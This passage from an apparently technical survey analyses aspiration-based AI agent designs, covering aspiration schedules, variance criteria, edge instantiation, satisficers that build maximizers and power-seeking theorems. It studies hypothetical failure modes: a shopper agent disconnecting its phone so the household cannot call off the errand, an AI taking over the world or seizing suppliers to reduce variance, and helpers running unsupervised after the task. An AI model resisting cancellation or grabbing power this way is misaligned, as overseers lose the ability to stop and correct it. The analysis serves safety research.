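With ten metrics, the set keeps 85% of its width until the last step and then collapses to a point, so the schedule has little effect on the early choices. A designer who wants the width to fall evenly could use 1 − 1/T as the shrink factor for any number of metrics. The volume would then fall to about 11% of its initial value in the first of the five steps, but volume probably matters less than width here.

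Dima and colleagues demonstrate their schedule in one run on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the middle and has ten steps. In each step, it can move to a neighbouring cell or stay. The Delta depends only on the cell the agent enters and consists of two random numbers drawn in advance. The square aspiration shrank smoothly to a point. When added to the Deltas already received, this point still lay inside the initial square, so the actual Total fell within the requested range. Other episodes may end outside the square, and a single run can't show how often that happens.

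### How a satisficer can drift off the maximum

A satisficer may maximize at the start, but the way the planner moves its interval can remove this option later.

Suppose the agent at the apple market must bring home at least two apples on average. Its state-aspiration is [2, 6], and it maximizes if it walks and buys two packs. If the free rule selects the bus instead, the action-aspiration shrinks to [2, 4], which is everything the bus allows. At the market, the anchor moves from 3 to 4.5 and the interval keeps its width of 2, so the new state-aspiration is [3.5, 5.5]. The feasible interval there is [3, 6], so the agent may no longer buy the second pack with certainty, only with a probability of up to 5/6.

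The upper end disappears because the market offers a wider range of Totals than the bus did on average, while the aspiration doesn't widen. If the agent walks instead, the two ranges are the same and the state-aspiration at the market is [3, 6], which includes the maximum. The shrink schedule would remove the maximum here too, because with two steps left it halves the width of the original interval, leaving [3, 5].

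Dima and colleagues point out that a planner with one metric can avoid the drift by applying the tracing map to the whole interval. At the market this gives [3, 6] after the bus as well, since the map sends the upper end of one interval to the upper end of the other. Whether the drift is welcome depends on the reason for asking for at least two apples. The drift makes maximization impossible in some additional situations, but which ones depends on chance and on the actions chosen along the way. It therefore can't replace an upper limit in the request.

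### Learning the intervals by trial

All these rules require the endpoints of the feasible intervals, which a planner computes from its world model. In the project's first attempt, the agent had to learn them instead. In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the expected return after each action and updates it with every reward it receives. A standard Q-learning agent then takes the action with the highest estimate.

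Dumas first replaced the maximum with a fixed relative position λ between the lowest and highest estimates. At λ = 1 the agent maximizes, at λ = 0 it minimizes, and in between it mixes two actions to reach the required value. In a repeated bandit problem, the expected return rises in proportion to λ, as desired. But if actions also influence the next state, λ can affect the return more than once. In one of his examples, the expected return is 20λ², so at λ = 0.5 it is 5 instead of 10. The return followed a similar curve in a grid-based boat race.

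A designer therefore can't get a given expected return by fixing the relative position at every step. Dumas then let λ vary, using the same kind of rescaling as the later planner. He also added a smoothing factor that pulls each new λ towards the previous one, so the agent wouldn't alternate between nearly minimizing and nearly maximizing.

The hard update was more stable than rescaling in his experiments, although only rescaling has the guarantee. A maximizer can do well with poor estimates as long as they rank the actions correctly, whereas rescaling needs accurate estimates. It also needs three sets of them (for the agent's own policy and for the two ends of the range), and each set affects what the agent does and therefore what it learns about the others.

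Early in training, the agent underestimated what it could still achieve, so it started every episode with maximizing actions, whatever its target, and overshot. Later in training, it still maximized at the start but learned to avoid rewards towards the end of the episode, which brought the average down to the target.

Training the two ends of the range separately, with more moderate policies in place of the maximizer and the minimizer, helped in some cases. In the bandit problem and the boat race, rescaling matched the hard update after a million training steps, but not after 100,000, when the estimates were still too low even though the policies had settled. The method did poorly in an empty room where the agent receives a reward only for reaching the exit.

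### Pulling the target back to the middle

The agent's choices can move the target away from the boundary as well as towards it. To encourage moves away, SatisfIA's code for agents with a single metric includes a penalty that grows as an action's aspiration gets further from the middle of the interval. The first score in the group's fourteen-apple problem grows in the same way.

It can also have the same odd effect, because the quickest way back to the middle may be to take extreme actions first. Suppose an agent wants 25 apples in thirty days and can buy at most one a day. If it buys one on each of the first twenty days, it needs five in the remaining ten, which is exactly the middle of the feasible range. If it spread its purchases evenly, the target would stay about 0.83 of the way up the range all month.

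Another penalty in the same code grows with the squared width of the interval of feasible Totals, which SatisfIA treats as a measure of power. An agent with a large weight on this term prefers states in which it can't influence the metric much. That may be a sensible precaution, but those states also leave the least room to correct for bad luck, so a designer who uses both penalties has to balance them. *Code for ADT2024 paper* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2024) provides a Python implementation for several metrics, which would allow a systematic comparison of such rules.

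### Targets that follow results

Economists have long used "aspiration" for a target that changes with experience. In 1962, Sauermann and Selten built aspiration adaptation theory on Simon's idea of satisficing.

In *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, Rosenfeld and Kraus describe a decision maker with several goal variables, such as a company's sales and brand recognition, that it can't combine into a single utility. Each variable has an aspiration level, and the variables are ranked by urgency. The decision maker raises the most urgent variable's level if that is feasible, then the next, and lowers a level if the current combination turns out to be infeasible. To pursue these levels, it adjusts what it controls directly, for instance by lowering the price by 10% and spending 15% more on marketing.

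To see whether people write programs in this way, Rosenfeld and Kraus studied over a hundred agents that computer science students had programmed for two optimization problems. In the first, the agent looks for a cheap television. Prices average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, each visit to another shop costs 15, and the best strategy is to stop at the first price of 789 or less. In the second, the agent sets the price and quality of a monopolist's product for fifty periods. Both problems had an optimal solution, and the students' grades depended on their agents' performance. Most of the agents still used rules of thumb, many of which resembled aspiration adaptation.

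Like the aspiration-set approach, the theory doesn't add the metrics up. But it describes how people cope when they don't know what is feasible, and it doesn't require the average result to match an initial request. Suppose the shopper whose purchases succeed with probability 0.8 starts with a target of 1.2 apples, raises it to 1.4 after a success on the first day and lowers it to 1.0 after a failure. If it meets the new target in expectation, it gets 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.32 apples on average, 10% more than the household asked for.

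Adjustments keep the original average only if the rises and falls cancel out on average. Since successes are four times as common as failures here, the target must fall four times as far after a failure as it rises after a success. Rescaling meets this condition because its forecast rises by 0.2 after a success and falls by 0.8 after a failure. A person who adapts their aspirations has no reason to keep to this ratio, and usually couldn't compute it without knowing the probabilities.

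## Why a moderate expected value can hide extreme actions

An expected Total is an average over all the ways an episode might go, so a central target restricts only this average. Heitzig's group illustrates the danger with an agent that is meant to return the Earth's climate to its pre-industrial state and whose only metric is global mean temperature. The agent can hit any feasible target exactly by tossing a weighted coin at the start and then either maximizing the temperature to the end, which would cause a runaway greenhouse effect, or minimizing it, which would cause an ice age.

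Suppose the agent can cool the Earth by up to 10 degrees or heat it by up to 30, and its target is an average change of −1 degree. Mixing the two extremes, it would heat the Earth by 30 degrees with probability 22.5% and cool it by 10 degrees with probability 77.5%. The target has a depth of 0.45, meaning it lies 45% of the way from the nearest edge of the range to the middle, but every outcome misses it by at least nine degrees.

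The group used this lottery only to prove that every target in the interval is feasible. It also considered an agent that tosses a coin at every step to choose between the most extreme actions. Some fixed probability gives the right average, although it is unclear how to compute it. In a long episode the final temperature might well be moderate, because the heating and cooling largely cancel, but the agent would spend the whole time heating or cooling the planet as hard as it can. A moderate average can therefore hide extreme outcomes, or extreme actions that lead to a moderate outcome.

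### Three ways to average one apple and one pear

The shopper can reach the centre of its triangle, (1, 1), by a lottery over the three corners, by a random choice every day, or by a fixed plan of an apple, then a pear, then nothing. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is different for each of the three.

| Policy | Possible numbers of apples | Variance in apples | Chance of exactly one apple and one pear |
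|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery over the three corners | 0 or 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Random choice every day | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| Apple, pear, nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The lottery has a variance of 2, the highest possible for a shopper who averages one apple. For an average of m apples, the maximum variance is m(3 − m), which is zero when m is 0 or 3 and largest when m is 1.5. Moving a target inwards from the corner (3, 0), where the shopper always brings home three apples, therefore permits more variation.

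The gap between the policies widens with time. Over thirty days, with the target (10, 10), the standard deviation of the number of apples is 14.1 under the lottery, 2.6 under daily random choice and zero under a fixed plan.

Adding more metrics of the usual kind doesn't help distinguish the lottery from daily random choice. Under both policies, the shopper buys an apple, buys a pear or does nothing with probability 1/3 each on any given day, so the policies have the same occupancy measure. They therefore give the same expected value for every metric whose daily change depends only on the day and the action, such as money spent or apples bought on the first morning.

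The same problem arises in imitation learning, where a program learns from demonstrations to act like an expert. Standard methods match the expert's occupancy measure. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* that this reproduces the expert's average return but not necessarily the expert's attitude to risk. They prove that the gap can be large even in a problem with only three steps, where every memoryless policy has a return distribution at least 0.5 away from the expert's in Wasserstein distance. This distance is the average amount by which one has to shift the outcomes of one distribution to obtain the other.

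Whether such differences matter depends on how often the task recurs and what its results are used for. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes criteria that evaluate the average outcome, each episode, or each step. The three criteria agree if the user's utility is a weighted sum of the metrics, but otherwise they can favour different policies. An aspiration for the expected Total applies to the average outcome, so it suits recurring errands better than one-off tasks.

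In their numerical example, three workers of different skill share three toxic tasks for thirty days. An agent trained on the average outcome protected the two more experienced workers and sacrificed the third. An agent trained on whole months kept all three near the monthly limit, although it sometimes exceeded the daily one. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the criterion. The monthly utility gives almost 1 for each worker far below the limit, 1/2 for each worker at it, and almost 0 for each worker far above it. Sacrificing one worker therefore scores nearly 2 even when each month is scored separately, while keeping all three at the limit scores 1.5. The second agent apparently hadn't found the best policy for its criterion, so the learning algorithms probably account for part of the difference.

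### Fourteen apples in a week

An agent that hits its target exactly every time can still take extreme actions. In the fourteen-apple problem, the agent can harvest or eat up to six apples a day for a week, so the Total can be anything from −42 to 42. The target of 14 is a third of the way from the middle of this range to its edge, which gives it a depth of 2/3. Harvesting two apples a day would reach the target.

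The first of Heitzig's two scores for avoiding extreme actions is the squared extremity of aspiration (SEA). If λ is again the relative position of an action's aspiration in that action's feasible interval, then

SEA = 4(λ − 1/2)².

The score is 0 in the middle and 1 at either end. The squared extremity of Delta (SED) uses the same formula, but λ is the position of the action's expected Delta between the smallest and largest Delta available in that step.

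Suppose the agent still needs e apples, harvests a of them today and has n days left after today. As long as the target stays feasible, the scores are

SEA = ((e − a)/(6n))² and SED = (a/6)².

On the first day, e is 14 and n is 6. Harvesting two apples gives an SEA of 0.11 and harvesting six gives 0.05, so an agent that minimizes SEA takes six. An agent that minimizes SED does nothing until the fifth day, when it has to start because the last two days can yield only twelve apples.

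| What the agent minimizes | Apples harvested on days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| SEA | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| SED | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum, as Heitzig calculated it | 6, 4, 2, 1, then 0 or 1 a day until it has fourteen |
| Sum, with both scores scaled as defined | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, then 4 and 5 in either order |

The third row is the published result, but its calculation adds (14 − a)² and a² without first dividing them by 36² and 6², as the definitions require. With the correct scaling, the agent does nothing on the first day and never harvests six apples. The sum therefore does better than Heitzig concluded, although the agent still leaves nine of the fourteen apples to the last two days.

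The formulas support Heitzig's diagnosis that the scores ignore later actions. The agent still has to harvest (e − a)/n apples a day on average after today, so SEA equals the SED of one average later day. The sum therefore counts only one of the n later days, which makes postponing the work look better than it is. If the agent instead minimizes SED + n·SEA, the best harvest is e/(n + 1), which is two apples on the first day and every day after.

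A farsighted score of this kind doesn't require guessing the weight n. One can add up the SED of all remaining days and compute the total backwards from the end of the episode, as with expected Totals. This works well here because only a large harvest counts as extreme.

SEA does keep the aspirations central. After the third day, the agent that minimizes SEA needs no more apples and can still gain or lose up to 24, so its remaining target is exactly in the middle of that range, at the greatest possible depth. But the agent got there by taking the most extreme action available twice in a row.

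### Reducing the variance

All the plans in the table end with exactly fourteen apples, so their variance is zero, and a variance criterion can't distinguish them from the plan of two apples a day. Such a criterion helps against erratic outcomes, such as those of the climate lottery, but not against extreme actions.

A simple way to discourage erratic outcomes is to prefer actions whose aspirations are close to the current state-aspiration. With a single metric, Heitzig scores an action by the squared difference between its aspiration and the state-aspiration, divided by the squared width of the state's feasible interval. For aspiration sets in several dimensions, Dima and colleagues suggest the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other.

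This rule, too, accounts for only one step ahead. For the agent that should bring home 2.5 apples from the market on average, the unreliable bus gets the best possible score because it leaves the aspiration unchanged. But an agent that takes the bus ends up with no apples a third of the time, three apples half the time and six apples a sixth of the time, a variance of 4.25. If it instead walks and buys one pack with probability 5/6, and otherwise stays at home, the variance is only 1.25, the lowest for this average. The rule doesn't account for the risk that the bus is late or the extra purchases needed to make up for it.

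Strictly minimizing the score can also leave hardly any room for safety criteria late in an episode, because few actions may then keep the aspiration unchanged, and sometimes none do.

Dima and colleagues therefore also give a farsighted method, which computes the variance recursively. Let M(s,a) be the expected squared length of the vector of future changes after action a, and M(s′) its average over the actions that the agent will take in the next state. Then

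M(s,a) = Σ T(s,a)(s′) · (|f(s,a,s′)|² + 2 f(s,a,s′)·V(s′) + M(s′)), summed over successor states s′,

Var(s,a) = M(s,a) − |Q(s,a)|²,

where V and Q are expected future Totals under the agent's own policy. For the bus, the trip itself brings no apples. At the market, the agent buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4, so M is 3/4 · 9 + 1/4 · 36 = 15.75. The bus arrives in time with probability 2/3, which makes M = 10.5 for the bus, and subtracting 2.5² gives 4.25 again.

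The calculation requires the probabilities of all later actions, but the planner normally samples one action at a time. The paper's supplement describes a version that computes these probabilities. With several metrics, the formula adds their variances. If a household counts pears in hundredths of a pear, the variance of the pear count rises 10,000-fold, and the agent's choices would then depend almost entirely on pears.

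Finding a policy with low variance can also be much harder than finding one with the right average. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that even deciding whether a zero-variance policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast in all cases. In the proof, the episode has a 50% chance of ending immediately with a total of zero. Otherwise, the agent is given whole numbers one at a time and must add or subtract each. The variance is zero only if this total is also zero, which requires splitting the numbers into two groups with equal sums, a well-known NP-hard problem.

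The difficulty depends on the size of the numbers and on which policies one allows. When rewards are whole numbers of limited size, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give workable algorithms that keep track of the running total. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) treats problems in which later rewards count for less. It fixes the mean in advance and then lowers the variance by policy iteration, which improves a policy step by step. But it searches mainly among deterministic policies with that mean.

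Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that an agent trying to keep variance low may even seek losses deliberately after unexpectedly large early gains, to bring its result back towards the average. In the fourteen-apple problem, an agent that found ten extra apples under a tree on the second-to-last evening would have to eat some of its stock to finish with fourteen.

### Constraints on the whole distribution

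*[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction* allows aspirations to constrain more than averages. In its example, a spaceship's expected position in one week should be a certain point between the Earth and the Sun, the total standard deviation of its position should be at most 100 km, and its speed relative to the point should be at most 1 km/h. A lottery between two distant places could give the right expected position but exceed the limit on standard deviation. An aspiration can also limit the probability of very low or very high outcomes, which is closer to what people usually mean by avoiding disaster.

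To meet such conditions, an agent generally has to remember what it has received so far. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show this with a two-step example. If the agent accepts a gamble in the first step, it gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the second step it can choose to add 0 or 1. An agent that remembers the first result can always finish with exactly 1, but without that memory it can avoid all variance only by declining the gamble, and then it gets nothing.

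Lazzati and Metelli show that for any expert, some policy based only on the day, the current state and the running total has exactly the same return distribution. Tracking the total enlarges the set of states. Recording both apples and pears raises the shopper's number of states from 4 to 20 over three days, and from 31 to 5,456 over thirty. If rewards can take many different values, the number of totals can grow exponentially, so Lazzati and Metelli round each reward to a grid. With H steps and a grid spacing of θ, rounding changes the return distribution by at most Hθ in Wasserstein distance.

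Bäuerle and Vasileiadis (2026), in *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind*, go furthest and prescribe the entire distribution of the cumulative reward. They train a neural network that takes the current state and the reward so far as input and chooses actions with some randomness. In their introductory example, a deterministic policy can only shift the distribution produced by noise in the environment, so the agent needs random actions to change its shape. They prove that training converges to a policy that small adjustments no longer improve, but this need not be the best policy. Even the best policy may not match the prescribed distribution exactly.

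They also find that different policies can produce the same distribution of the Total, so even complete control over that distribution doesn't guarantee moderate actions. Harvesting 6, 6 and 2 apples and harvesting two a day both give fourteen apples with certainty, so no condition on the Total can favour one over the other. A designer who wants to exclude large daily harvests has to measure them separately, for instance by adding the sum of the squared Deltas as a metric. This sum is 28 for two apples a day and 76 for either plan with two harvests of six.

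### When reliability lies on the boundary

Variance can't simply serve as a metric in an aspiration set, because the achievable pairs of mean and variance need not form a convex region. For example, a shopper can plan to buy exactly zero apples or exactly one, and both plans have zero variance. But any plan that averages half an apple has a variance of at least 1/4. Mannor and Tsitsiklis instead use the expected square, because the achievable pairs of mean and expected square form a polytope. The variance is the expected square minus the square of the mean.

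For the shopper, the square of the number of apples is a valid metric once the state records how many apples are in the bag. Buying another apple when there are already x increases the square by 2x + 1. If the number of apples and its square are the only metrics, the feasible region has corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), one for each number of apples that the shopper can buy with certainty.

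In this region, the vertex (1, 1) represents getting exactly one apple every time. The fixed plan of an apple, a pear and nothing leads there. Daily random choice has an average square of 5/3, so its point lies inside the region. The lottery over the corners has an average square of 3, so its point lies on the long side from (0, 0) to (3, 9). When the metrics were apples and pears, all three policies had the same central expected Total.

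With the extra metric, the lottery thus counts as extreme, but so does the most reliable plan. If m is the average number of apples and q is the average of the squared number, the fixed plan maximizes 2m − q, so it minimizes the expected squared distance from one apple. A shopper who always buys exactly one apple is therefore a maximizer by the definition used so far. If pears are a third metric, the vertex becomes an edge, because the shopper can still average anywhere from zero to two pears. Adding the squared number of pears as a metric makes the plan a vertex again.

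This plan is harmless, and moving the target into the interior would make it worse. At (1, 1.1), for example, the shopper might have to bring home no apples in 5% of episodes and two apples in another 5%. A household has no reason to want these errors. Whether a boundary target is dangerous depends on which quantity the agent pushes to its limit and what it has to do to reach that limit.

A designer can allow full reliability without requiring it by limiting the expected squared distance from one apple, q − 2m + 1. A limit of 0.5 gives a convex aspiration set that includes the vertex but excludes both the lottery and daily random choice. Such a limit is also useful when perfect reliability would require an extreme action. Suppose each attempt to buy an apple succeeds with probability 0.8. A shopper that tries every day until it has one then fails in only 0.8% of episodes. If it could also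 guarantee an apple by reserving the shop's entire stock, it would have to do so to meet a requirement of perfect reliability, but under a limit of 0.01 it could keep trying each day.

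## Extreme outcomes in quantities the aspiration does not mention

A designer can limit large daily harvests only after thinking of them. No list of metrics contains everything people care about, so an agent that keeps every listed quantity moderate may still push an unlisted one to its limit.

### Why a stated goal can have a weird best solution

Edge instantiation means fulfilling a stated goal through a weird extreme case that its author did not have in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, illustrates it with Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making people smile. A program could learn to recognize smiles from pictures. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. It wouldn't need any ill will to do this, because making each smile as small as possible produces the most smiles.

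The argument has three premises:

1. The stated goal leaves out things that people care about.
2. Maximizing the quantities in the goal tends to push other quantities to extremes.
3. A strong search finds these extremes, including ones that no person would have thought of.

It also assumes that the system doesn't care what its author meant unless somebody has built it to care.

Stuart Russell writes in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

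*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this. In its model, people want more of every attribute of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between attributes. A robot maximizes an objective that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. If the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and spend the freed resources on an attribute in its objective. If an ignored attribute can fall far enough, there is no limit to how badly people can fare, provided that changing the world too much in any direction is, roughly, either impossible or bad.

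The main example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. No attribute can be negative, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If the designers measure only revenue and quality, and the system maximizes the sum of those two, each reaches about 7.1 while diversity and well-being are zero. Utility is then about 14.1, compared with a maximum of 20 when each attribute is 5.

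Now suppose the designers ask for exactly 4 units each of revenue and quality. This uses up 32 of the 100, so diversity and well-being can both be as high as 5.8 or as low as zero, and utility can be anywhere from 8 to 19.7. The moderate target allows a much better result than maximization, but also a much worse one.

The proof fails for an interior target because the robot has no further use for the freed resources once it has reached the target. The premise about maximization therefore no longer holds for the listed metrics. But the goal still omits some quantities, and a strong search can still find extreme ways to fulfil it. Whether the agent uses them depends on how it chooses among the policies that the target allows.

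### Quiet and loud shopping

Suppose the shopper can do each of its three actions, including doing nothing, quietly or loudly. The loud version has the same effect on the fruit but also does one unit of damage, for instance by waking the neighbours. The designer hasn't thought of noise, so the metrics are still apples and pears.

In these metrics, the feasible region is the same triangle as before. With damage as a third metric, it would be a prism of height 3 over this triangle, because the shopper can be loud on any number of days whatever it buys. The target (1, 1) is therefore compatible with any expected damage from 0 to 3, as are the point (1.5, 1.5) on the long side and the corner (3, 0). In this example, moving the target inwards does not narrow the range of possible damage.

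The actual damage depends on how the shopper chooses between the two forms. Suppose a loud action takes one hour and a quiet one takes two, and the planner applies the earlier softmin rule with duration in hours as the score. Every policy in the table has an expected Total of (1, 1).

| Choice between the quiet and the loud form | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| Always quiet | 0 |
| At random | 1.5 |
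| Softmin on duration, β = 1 | 2.19 |
| Softmin on duration, β = 3 | 2.86 |
| Always the faster form | 3 |

The shopper in the last row is at the exact centre of the triangle but on the top face of the prism. It does as much damage as any policy can, although neither the user nor the designer wanted damage. Even a mild preference for speed raises the damage almost halfway from its level under random choice to this maximum.

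A full-support policy can't end up on the top face. The earlier proof works for any choice of metrics, so the expected Total of such a policy stays in the relative interior even if one adds metrics nobody has thought of yet. Interior placement without randomization doesn't guarantee this. But the policy can still be very close to the face. With β = 3, the shopper uses all six actions and does 95% of the maximum damage.

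Depth can help limit hidden damage if the designer uses it to allow for harmless behaviour. Suppose the agent follows the uniformly random policy with probability equal to the target's depth δ, and another policy the rest of the time. The random policy does 1.5 units of damage on average and the other policy at most 3, so average damage can't exceed 3 − 1.5δ. This limit is 2.7 for (1.4, 1.4) and 1.5 for (1, 1). Replacing the random policy with one that imitates a household that also averages (1, 1) but is loud on only 5% of days lowers the limits to 2.43 and 0.15.

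A base policy that chooses actions uniformly at random may be quite harmful. If each quiet action had nine loud variants, for example, the random shopper would do 2.7 units of damage. This is a small example of Heitzig's worry that the harmful ways to fulfil a request may not be rare.

### When the middle of the region is extreme

Stuart Armstrong tests Russell's observation on ordinary targets in the forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*. In his example, an AI that makes widgets can choose among five policies. It can make 10 widgets by working conventionally, 15 by working efficiently, 30 by using new methods, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, or 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world and turning everything to widget production. A maximizer would take over the world, but an AI with a target of 15 widgets can meet it by working efficiently.

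This example is awkward for interior placement. The feasible region extends from 10 to 10⁶⁰ widgets, so its centre is at about 5 × 10⁵⁹. The sensible request for 15 widgets has a depth of 10⁻⁵⁹ relative to the centre's depth, which puts it practically on the boundary. To fulfil a request at the centre, the AI would have to take over the world with a probability of about one half. The middle of the feasible region may therefore become less moderate as an agent becomes more capable.

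Moderate reference policies avoid this problem. If the designer measures depth only within the range of the first three policies, from 10 to 30 widgets, the centre is at 20 and the request for 15 has a depth of 1/2. But the designer then has to know which policies are moderate, and can't learn this from the shape of the region.

Armstrong's own concern is variance. An obvious way to make an AI aim for 15 widgets is to give it the utility −(v − 15)², where v is the number it makes. The expected utility is

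−Var(v) − (E(v) − 15)².

Efficient production satisfies the second term. The first term rewards the AI for making its output more predictable than anything in ordinary life, for example by building excess capacity, taking control of its supply chain or removing people who might interfere.

An aspiration for the expected number of widgets doesn't have this variance term, so a factory with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 2 fulfils it completely. But the incentive returns if the designer adds variance as a secondary criterion. If the AI could reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 by seizing its suppliers, the softmin rule, with the variance as the score and β = 1, would make seizing them 54 times as likely as ordinary production. An upper limit of 5 on the variance, which both policies meet, would be safer.

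### One maximizing stage is enough

Yudkowsky anticipated that people would try to solve edge instantiation with agents that settle for less than the maximum. In one of his examples, an agent tasked with filling a cauldron accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999. Adding four buckets of water qualifies, but so does flooding the building. If any stage of the program ranks these plans by another standard, even if only to minimize disk use, the agent may choose to flood the building.

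Something similar could happen in the planner of Dima and colleagues, which may need a reference policy that buys as many apples as possible. With quiet and loud actions, eight pure policies do this equally well, and the algorithm has to return one of them. If it breaks ties by taking the first action on the list, and the programmer happened to list the loud forms first, this reference policy is loud every day, even if no part of the program favours noise. Breaking ties at random would reduce the policy's expected damage from 3 to 1.5.

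A designer who finds out about the noise can add it as a metric and limit it to 0.1. But if each action has a third form that is as fast as the loud one and blocks a fire exit instead of making noise, a selection stage that favours speed will switch to that form. Yudkowsky calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. It suggests that the selection stage needs at least as much attention as the list of metrics.

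### Building a maximizer to do the work

An agent that doesn't maximize anything might still create something that does. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong considers an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility exceeds a threshold. A maximizer of the same utility would do at least as well, so if the agent has found a complicated plan that meets the threshold, it could also meet it by turning itself into a maximizer. This may be easier for an agent that can modify itself.

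As several readers objected, an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change, but it also has no reason to stay the same, so its tie-breaking rule determines what it does. One reader described a case in which the agent does have a reason to change. Sally is a satisficer who wants at least nine paperclips in expectation, and she is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she can decline and get ten instead. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, which gives her an average of only 8.5. To meet her threshold, she has to become a maximizer before the toss.

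The problem arises because Sally applies the same threshold after the toss as before it. Heitzig's planner for a single metric would adjust its target instead. Before the toss, the feasible interval runs from 8.5 to 9, so a target of 9 is at the top. After a win, the interval runs from 9 to 10 and the target becomes 10, again the top, so the agent declines the nine paperclips. It doesn't have to rewrite itself, although a target of 9 requires it to maximize. With a target of 8.75, in the middle of the interval, it would toss another coin after winning to decide whether to accept the nine paperclips.

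Another reader pointed out that the motive disappears if the target has an upper limit, because a maximizer would overshoot a target of, say, 8 to 11 paperclips. An interior target has this advantage in every direction. A shopper with the target (1, 1) can't delegate the errand to a helper that maximizes apples, because the helper would come back with three apples and no pears.

But the shopper could still carry out the lottery over the corners by choosing at random among three maximizing helpers, one for each corner, unless the designer also limits the variance.

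Another problem is that the metrics count only what happens before the episode ends. As one of Armstrong's readers notes, a helper may continue unsupervised after the original agent has what it wanted. If the shopper's helper keeps collecting apples from the fourth day onwards, the shopper has still fulfilled its aspiration. A hand-written decision rule doesn't prevent this, because it governs which actions the agent chooses, not the programs those actions start. Heitzig's group acknowledges that such outsourcing could be a problem.

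### Modest goals that other people oppose

A commenter on the SatisfIA posts argued that the problem comes from conflict between goals and has little to do with maximization. An AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips may expect people to shut it down when they learn of its plan. The surest way to get its paperclips may then be to take away people's ability to interfere.

In his reply, Heitzig traces such conflicts to people, because an AI system gets its task from a person. The system should reject a task that is likely to interfere with what others want, and for the most powerful systems a human jury might have to approve each plan. He expects such a jury to reject almost all maximizing goals. This division of labour is plausible, but it means the protection in the paperclip case comes from the jury, not the form of the goal.

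The target's position does affect whether the agent has to resist interference. Suppose only apples count, and there is a 50% chance that the household will phone after the first day to call off the errand. The shopper can prevent this by disconnecting its phone. It can then get 3 apples, compared with an average of at most 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 if it leaves the phone connected. A target of 3 requires disconnecting the phone, and a target of 2.5 requires doing so at least half the time. For targets up to 2, the shopper can leave the phone connected.

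However, the aspiration doesn't require the shopper to leave the phone connected, and a secondary criterion may favour disconnecting it. With a target of 2 and the phone connected, the shopper has to buy an apple whenever it can, so it ends up with one apple or three, a variance of 1. With the phone disconnected, it can buy exactly two apples every time, so a rule that favours low variance would lead it to disconnect the phone.

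### Counting the ways to gain power

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) argues that many kinds of agent tend to gain power and keep their options open, whether or not they maximize. One example is a simplified game in which Pac-Man can either go left and die at once, or stay alive and reach a cherry or an apple.

Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximizer chooses death in the two orderings that give death a utility of 10, and survival in the other four. A satisficer that picks at random among all outcomes with a utility of at least 3 is certain to survive in the two orderings that give death a utility of 0, and is equally likely to die or survive in the other four. Survival has the advantage in both cases because it leads to more outcomes than death does.

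The general theorem applies to any decision rule with an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function. Suppose that every setting of the parameter that makes the agent favour a set of outcomes A can be rearranged in n ways that make it favour another set B, without counting any rearranged setting twice. Then at least n times as many of the rearranged settings favour B as favour A. If B contains the outcomes that require power, most settings lead to an agent that seeks power.

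An agent's ability also matters. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, a well-known early learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so changing its reward can't redirect it to the other rooms. Algorithms that explore better can be redirected, and Turner and Tadepalli expect this to become more common as algorithms improve. They also note that choosing outcomes at random is different from choosing actions at random. A Pac-Man that moves aimlessly soon dies, but one that picks a random destination and plans a route to it has to stay alive. An aspiration-based agent also plans, so some randomness in its choices doesn't make it as harmless as an agent that acts aimlessly.

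The same kind of counting shows a weakness of interior targets. Suppose the shopper makes a single purchase from twelve kinds of fruit. Two are on the shop floor and ten are in a storeroom that it needs a key to enter, so ten of the twelve requests for a single kind of fruit require the key. If each kind is a metric, the central target is 1/12 of each, and the shopper needs the key with probability 5/6. Every interior target requires the key at least some of the time. Only requests for fruit from the shop floor never require it, and they lie on the boundary.

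Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that results of this kind are too weak to support the argument that power-seeking AI is an existential risk. One reason for caution is that the theorem counts rearranged parameter settings without measuring how likely people are to choose them. A household, for example, is much more likely to ask for apples than for a random fruit from the storeroom.

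### Do the safety criteria notice the damage?

Heitzig accepts that the results apply to satisficers and quantilizers. He doubts they apply to his own design, because they seem to him to assume that the agent chooses at random among acceptable plans, whereas he wants his agent to choose by explicit safety criteria.

This is only partly right about the mathematics. Turner and Tadepalli do define satisficing as uniformly random choice, and their result on quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution. But they also prove a theorem for every rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. The theorem doesn't require random choice, and it would cover an agent that looks for an option whose expected utility equals a given target.

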